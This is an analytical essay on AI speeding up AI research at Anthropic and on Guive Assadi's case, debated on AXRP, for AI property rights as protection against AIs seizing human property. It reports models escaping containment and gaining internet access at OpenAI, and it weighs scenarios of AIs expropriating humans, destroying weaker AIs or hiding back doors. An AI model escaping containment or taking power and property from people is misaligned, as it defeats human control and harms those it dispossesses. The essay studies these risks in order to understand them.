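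METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers told METR of early signs that this could change soon. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

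METR also found no convincing evidence that a shortage of computing or data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. This finding applies only while suppliers keep delivering, so it does not show that the AI could manage if they stopped. Outsiders cannot fully check any of these findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers go faster.

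### Withholding computing in practice

Two pauses at the AI company OpenAI in 2026 show that a developer could still withhold computing power from its own most advanced models. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also mentions early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the company's critical level of hacking ability.

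The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed training its frontier models and running them internally on 1 October. The pause had therefore covered OpenAI's own use of these models as well as their training.

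The pauses are good evidence that these models still ran on computers that OpenAI controlled and could deny them, but weaker evidence about an AI that tries to keep itself running. The company chose when to stop and when to start again, and 11 days without training was a much smaller loss than giving up its best models for good would have been. A developer that relies on AI for most of its code and much of its research loses more by switching it off, so people may become less willing to use this leverage while they still have it.

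OpenAI also could not withhold anyone else's computing power. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. To stop all AI development, the companies and governments that control advanced computing would have had to act together, like the coalition of suppliers in Mohseni's model.

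## Whether AIs would spare human property to protect their own

In the models so far, an AI that does not care about humans, no longer needs their work and cannot be hurt by them has no reason to leave them their property. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that it might have a reason if AIs own property themselves, because each would have to worry that taking property from humans would make its own less secure. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. Daniel Filan raised objections with him in a February 2026 interview on Filan's AI risk podcast, AXRP, titled *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*.

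Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to have property rights, but their proposal relies on AIs continuing to buy human work. Assadi's argument is meant to hold even if humans do nothing useful and live entirely on rent, dividends and interest.

### Why an AI might fear being next

Assadi would give rights only to AIs whose goals stay much the same across situations. He did not think this was true of current models yet. These AIs could refuse work, earn wages, sign contracts and own land or shares. Humans could own anything except the AIs.

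For some years humans and AIs would work side by side, because AIs are much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. AIs would build up property under human law by saving part of their wages. By the time human work lost its value, AIs would depend on the same contracts and markets as everyone else.

The AIs would also differ in ability. Suppose there are three kinds, A, B and C, with A the weakest and C the strongest. If the others seize human property because humans no longer produce anything, the A AIs can see that newer systems will one day leave them, too, with savings but no work. They therefore have reason to oppose the seizure. The B AIs have the same reason to worry about C, and the C AIs about whatever comes later.

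How much this fear matters depends on when an AI expects to become obsolete. Suppose an A AI owns property worth 100, spends the income from it, and would get 10 if the AIs seized human property and shared it out. It expects to be obsolete in ten years. At an annual discount factor of 0.9, losing the 100 then is equivalent to losing about 35 now, so it should turn down the 10 if the seizure raises the chance of that loss by more than 29 percentage points. If it expects to be useful for 30 years, the loss is equivalent to only about 4 now, and it would take the 10 even if it were sure to lose its own property later. For a more patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.99, losing the 100 in 30 years is equivalent to losing about 74 now.

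Assadi compares humans with the people of Alaska, whose property is worth about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to remove Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next, and would work and invest less. This is plausible because $1 trillion, shared equally, would bring each person in the other states about $3,000, which is poor compensation for a real risk of losing a house.

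Filan asked why a company would pay to build an AI that could then demand wages. Assadi suggested that the company could train the AI to hand over its wages, or that the law could give the company a share of them. Filan objected that a company able to train an AI to give up its wages could also train it to respect human property, which would leave little need for AI rights. Assadi agreed, provided such training were sure to work forever. He expects the first AIs to be easy to align, but he expects values to drift over later generations and wants the property system in place before that happens.

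### What confiscation did to Russia

Assadi's main historical evidence is war communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The government nationalised industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and tried to end private trade. *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison 2011) estimates Russia's national income in these years, and *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich 2012) describes how the economy collapsed. Their figures broadly support the ones Assadi gave in the interview.

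| Measure | Fall given by Assadi | Fall given by Harrison and Markevich |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | 80% | about 75% |
| Urban wages | about two-thirds | 96% in money, but workers also received goods |
| Food | 40% (grain harvest) | over 50% (food available per person) |

Harrison and Markevich measure from before the First World War, whereas Assadi gave no starting year. The starting year matters because national income had already fallen by 18 per cent between 1913 and 1917. But by 1921 it was down by more than 60 per cent, so most of the collapse came after the Bolsheviks took power.

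Markevich and Harrison think that confiscation did more damage than the fighting in the civil war. Half of the decline in large-scale industry came in 1918, before the heaviest battles, and the losses were concentrated in the sectors that the state nationalised. Even in provinces without fighting, peasants cut the area they sowed by 12 per cent between 1917 and 1919, compared with a fifth in provinces with fighting. This is good evidence that confiscation was very harmful. But it probably does not account for the whole industrial decline, because large factories had grown on war orders, which would have shrunk anyway after Russia made peace with Germany in March 1918.

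The Bolsheviks, however, took grain and factories from people who were producing things, whereas AIs would take land and shares from people who were not. The closest Russian parallel is the seizure of the aristocracy's estates, which seems to have pleased the peasants rather than frightened them. According to Harrison and Markevich, village communities took most of the land, and the Bolsheviks gained some peasant loyalty as a result.

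Perhaps the peasants should have worried about their own property. The villages also took land from farmers who had enclosed their plots, and the state soon began confiscating grain. It first accused the richer peasants of hoarding, then held whole villages responsible for deliveries. Expropriation did spread, as Assadi's argument would predict, but the people it reached next had taken part in the first seizures.

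### Drawing the line at humans

Filan mainly objected that property rights are valuable because they let people who do useful work plan and invest. If humans produce nothing, protecting their property adds little. Alaskans work, own guns and are much like other Americans, so the reasons for sparing them may not apply to humans among far more capable AIs. The AIs could take property only from those who produce nothing, without threatening any AI that works, even the weakest.

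Assadi replied that the weakest working AI will one day stop working, and that a rule against idle owners is bad for anyone who plans to retire. His argument holds only if AIs keep replacing one another long after human work has lost its value. Filan found this plausible, though he suggested that improvement might reach a physical limit. Assadi answered that changes in fashion or in how companies work could still make an old system useless. He added that if AIs could stay useful through upgrades, humans might be able to upgrade themselves too. Filan thought this would be harder, because designers can build an AI to accept upgrades, whereas nobody designed the human brain.

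Some AIs may be so capable that they never expect to become obsolete. Assadi thinks they would still not seize human property if they employed weaker AIs, who might strike or demand higher pay after a seizure. Suppose the strongest AIs pay the weaker ones 40 a year and could take human property worth 60. If the weaker AIs then demanded 20 per cent more, the extra 8 a year would cost 80 in present value at a discount factor of 0.9, so the strongest AIs would leave the property alone. If the weaker AIs demanded only 10 per cent more, the cost would be 40, and the strongest AIs would take the property.

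Filan pointed out in the AXRP interview that the strongest AIs could instead destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first. He also expected small models to remain the best choice for simple, repetitive work, so the strongest AIs would just have to replace the ones they destroyed. Filan thought owners might protect valuable computers too well for the threat to work, and both regarded this as an open question. Either way, the weaker AIs' leverage comes from work they can withhold, and it protects humans only if those AIs treat an attack on humans as a threat to themselves.

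AIs might not spare human property to protect their own, because they could adopt a rule that protects only AIs' property. That rule would still cover an AI that became obsolete. Foreign investors seem to draw a similar line, since Wellhausen found that when a government breaks a contract with a foreign firm, it mainly alarms other firms of the same nationality.

Assadi doubts that AIs would divide the world this way. Most natural divisions between groups do not lead to war, and he expects alliances that include both humans and AIs. He thinks the division between humans and AIs would matter most if humans denied AIs all rights, and points out that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing of free people. This is a good reason to expect less hostility from AIs that have rights. But even AIs that are not hostile could follow the AI-only rule if they wanted human property and did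 not see the treatment of humans as a sign of how they would be treated themselves.

### AIs that coordinate better than people

Filan also asked whether AIs might coordinate in ways humans could not take part in. People, similarly, take what they want from animals without worrying about the precedent they set. In reply, Assadi draws on Katja Grace's argument that people do not trade with ants because they cannot explain an offer to them. If people could, they might pay ants to clean the insides of pipes. Humans do understand offers, and large differences in sophistication need not prevent trade. For example, Amazon does not take ice cream from a beach vendor, even though he may not understand its corporate structure or software.

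Police and courts also protect the ice-cream seller, but in Assadi's future AIs might run those too.

Filan then observed that pigs can understand a rule against killing well enough to benefit from it, yet people kill them. Assadi replied that animals do not keep such a rule themselves, and that most people have never considered that AIs might one day judge how humans treat weaker creatures, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. Filan's impression was that most people who work on AI risk are still not vegetarians, even though they have considered this. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the fear of setting a bad example can be weak even among people who understand the argument.

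If AIs could coordinate perfectly, they would not need property rights to settle disputes among themselves. Assadi thinks perfect coordination is unlikely, because even rational parties can fail to agree when they have private information or cannot commit to keeping their promises. AIs could show one another their internal code, but neural networks are hard to interpret. They could jointly build another AI to enforce an agreement, but one side might hide a back door in it.

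But a seizure does not need every AI to take part. Filan imagined that each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to take human property, and that the first attempt makes others more likely. Among 100 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 39 per cent, and among 500 it is about 92 per cent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, though he thought AIs might police one another to protect the system.

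He concedes that his argument fails for a single AI that can do everything itself, since it would not need to reassure anyone, and for a well-coordinated group of AIs that rapidly outgrows the rest of the world economy. In his essay he puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software, which could produce such an AI, at 5 to 10 per cent. A runaway would require each doubling of total research effort to more than double the software's efficiency. Assadi thinks there is perhaps an even chance that recent research has met this condition, but he expects lower returns during a runaway, because there would be little time to build more chips or gather new data.

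Assadi made that estimate of 5 to 10 per cent by January 2026, months before METR reported that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. The acceleration METR measured is much less than a runaway, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on his estimate. Assadi also guessed that the risk of human extinction or enslavement would be 5 to 10 per cent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they did not.

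### Tasmania, the Cherokees and partial seizure

Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case of a stronger society taking everything from a weaker one and gaining by it. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population lost many technologies, though scholars dispute how many. Europeans who arrived around 1800 found no central authority to negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in scattered fighting and sent the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out. A small community descends from Tasmanian women and the seal hunters who took them as wives.

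Assadi expects humans to fare better because the gap in ability between humans and AIs will start small, and the two will have shared a property system for a long time before the gap becomes enormous. Tasmania had neither protection, so it cannot show whether a shared property system would be enough once the gap is very wide.

The Cherokees are a better test. They had adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one, and they had treaties with the United States. President Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway. Assadi argues, perhaps rightly, that this was against America's interests, because other tribes then had less reason to trust its offers and the wars that followed were more costly.

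Assadi notes that most conquerors left the conquered with some property. The Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their fields into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to collect taxes instead. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. But Chinese farmers could pay taxes because they kept farming, and Assadi himself says the Aztec royals made Mexico easier to run. Both groups still supplied something their conquerors wanted, unlike the humans in his scenario.

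Filan asked about smaller losses, such as humans losing a tenth of their property in a war. Assadi accepted that partial expropriation can be rational. His example was Thomas Jefferson's plan to press Native American tribes into exchanging most of their land for ploughs and training in modern farming. He expects wars and revolutions to continue and some owners to lose property in them, but thinks AIs that could grow rich legally would have little reason to fight humans.

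Slow losses may be more dangerous than sudden ones, because they alarm other owners less. If humans spent everything their property earned, a special tax of 5 per cent a year on its value would take half of it in about 14 years. AIs might regard this as ordinary taxation and see no threat to their own property.

### What AIs would gain by including humans

*Why do elites extend property rights* (Langtry 2024) presents a model that can be used to ask whether AIs would benefit directly from securing human property. In the model, an elite can take whatever other people have, so those people produce nothing. If the elite admits some of them and gives them secure property rights, it has to share what it steals among more members, so each gains less from stealing. Once the elite is large enough, its members prefer to spend the outsiders' resources on public goods, such as roads, which everyone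 can use. The remaining outsiders then have a reason to work.

Suppose there are 100 people, 10 of them in the elite, and each person has raw materials worth 10. Every unit spent on public goods is worth 0.05 to each person. If the elite steals, the 90 outsiders produce nothing and each member gets 90 × 10 ÷ 10 = 90. With 20 members, public goods are worth as much to each of them as stealing, and Langtry assumes they then choose public goods. If the 80 remaining outsiders respond by producing 20 each, every member gets 80 × 30 × 0.05 = 120, so the elite gains by admitting ten more people.

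If the outsiders could produce nothing, each member would get only 80 × 10 × 0.05 = 40 from public goods, so the elite would stay small and steal. Humans who only own things are in this position. Langtry finds that an elite is less willing to extend rights when there is more to steal, so owning more makes their position worse. Even when the elite chooses public goods, it uses up the outsiders' resources. The outsiders benefit because they share in what the elite builds, but humans might get little from a network built for AIs.

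The model better fits an earlier stage of Assadi's story, when humans have property rights and AIs do not. Humans could then gain by giving rights to AIs that would work or invest more as a result. Langtry compares the model with China after 1978, where the Communist Party gave more people economic rights without giving up power, and the economy grew rapidly.

Langtry also assumes that the elite cannot take back rights it has granted. The model therefore cannot prove Assadi wrong, because the dispute is about whether AIs would take back rights that humans already have. It does show that his argument has to rest on what AIs fear from one another, since secure property rights would not lead idle humans to produce more for the AIs.

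### Growing richer while owning less

Humans could keep everything they own and still lose control of the economy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned much of Europe's capital and dominated its politics. They lost most of that power over the next two centuries, even in many countries that never seized their estates on a large scale. New fortunes from factories and railways grew much faster than the income from farmland.

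AI could create new kinds of wealth in the same way. Suppose humans own 100 and AIs own 1, and human property grows by 5 per cent a year while the AIs' new businesses grow by 20 per cent. After 40 years humans own about 700 and AIs own about 1,470, so the human share has fallen from 99 per cent to 32 per cent. Ten years later it is 11 per cent.

Humans could slow the decline in their share of wealth by investing in new businesses. But much of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new firms, which outsiders find hard to identify early and which may need little outside money. If existing owners keep 90 per cent of the wealth in each new generation of companies and newcomers get the rest, the original owners' share falls below half after seven generations. Shareholders also depend on managers, and people who cannot follow what an AI-run company is doing may be unable to tell whether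 it pays them what it owes.

Assadi accepts that AIs will eventually own most property. AIs would gain less by seizing a smaller human share, which helps his argument. But humans would also have less influence over the laws that protect what they own. Even with secure ownership, a sevenfold increase in wealth would not keep them comfortable if AIs bid up the price of land and energy tenfold.
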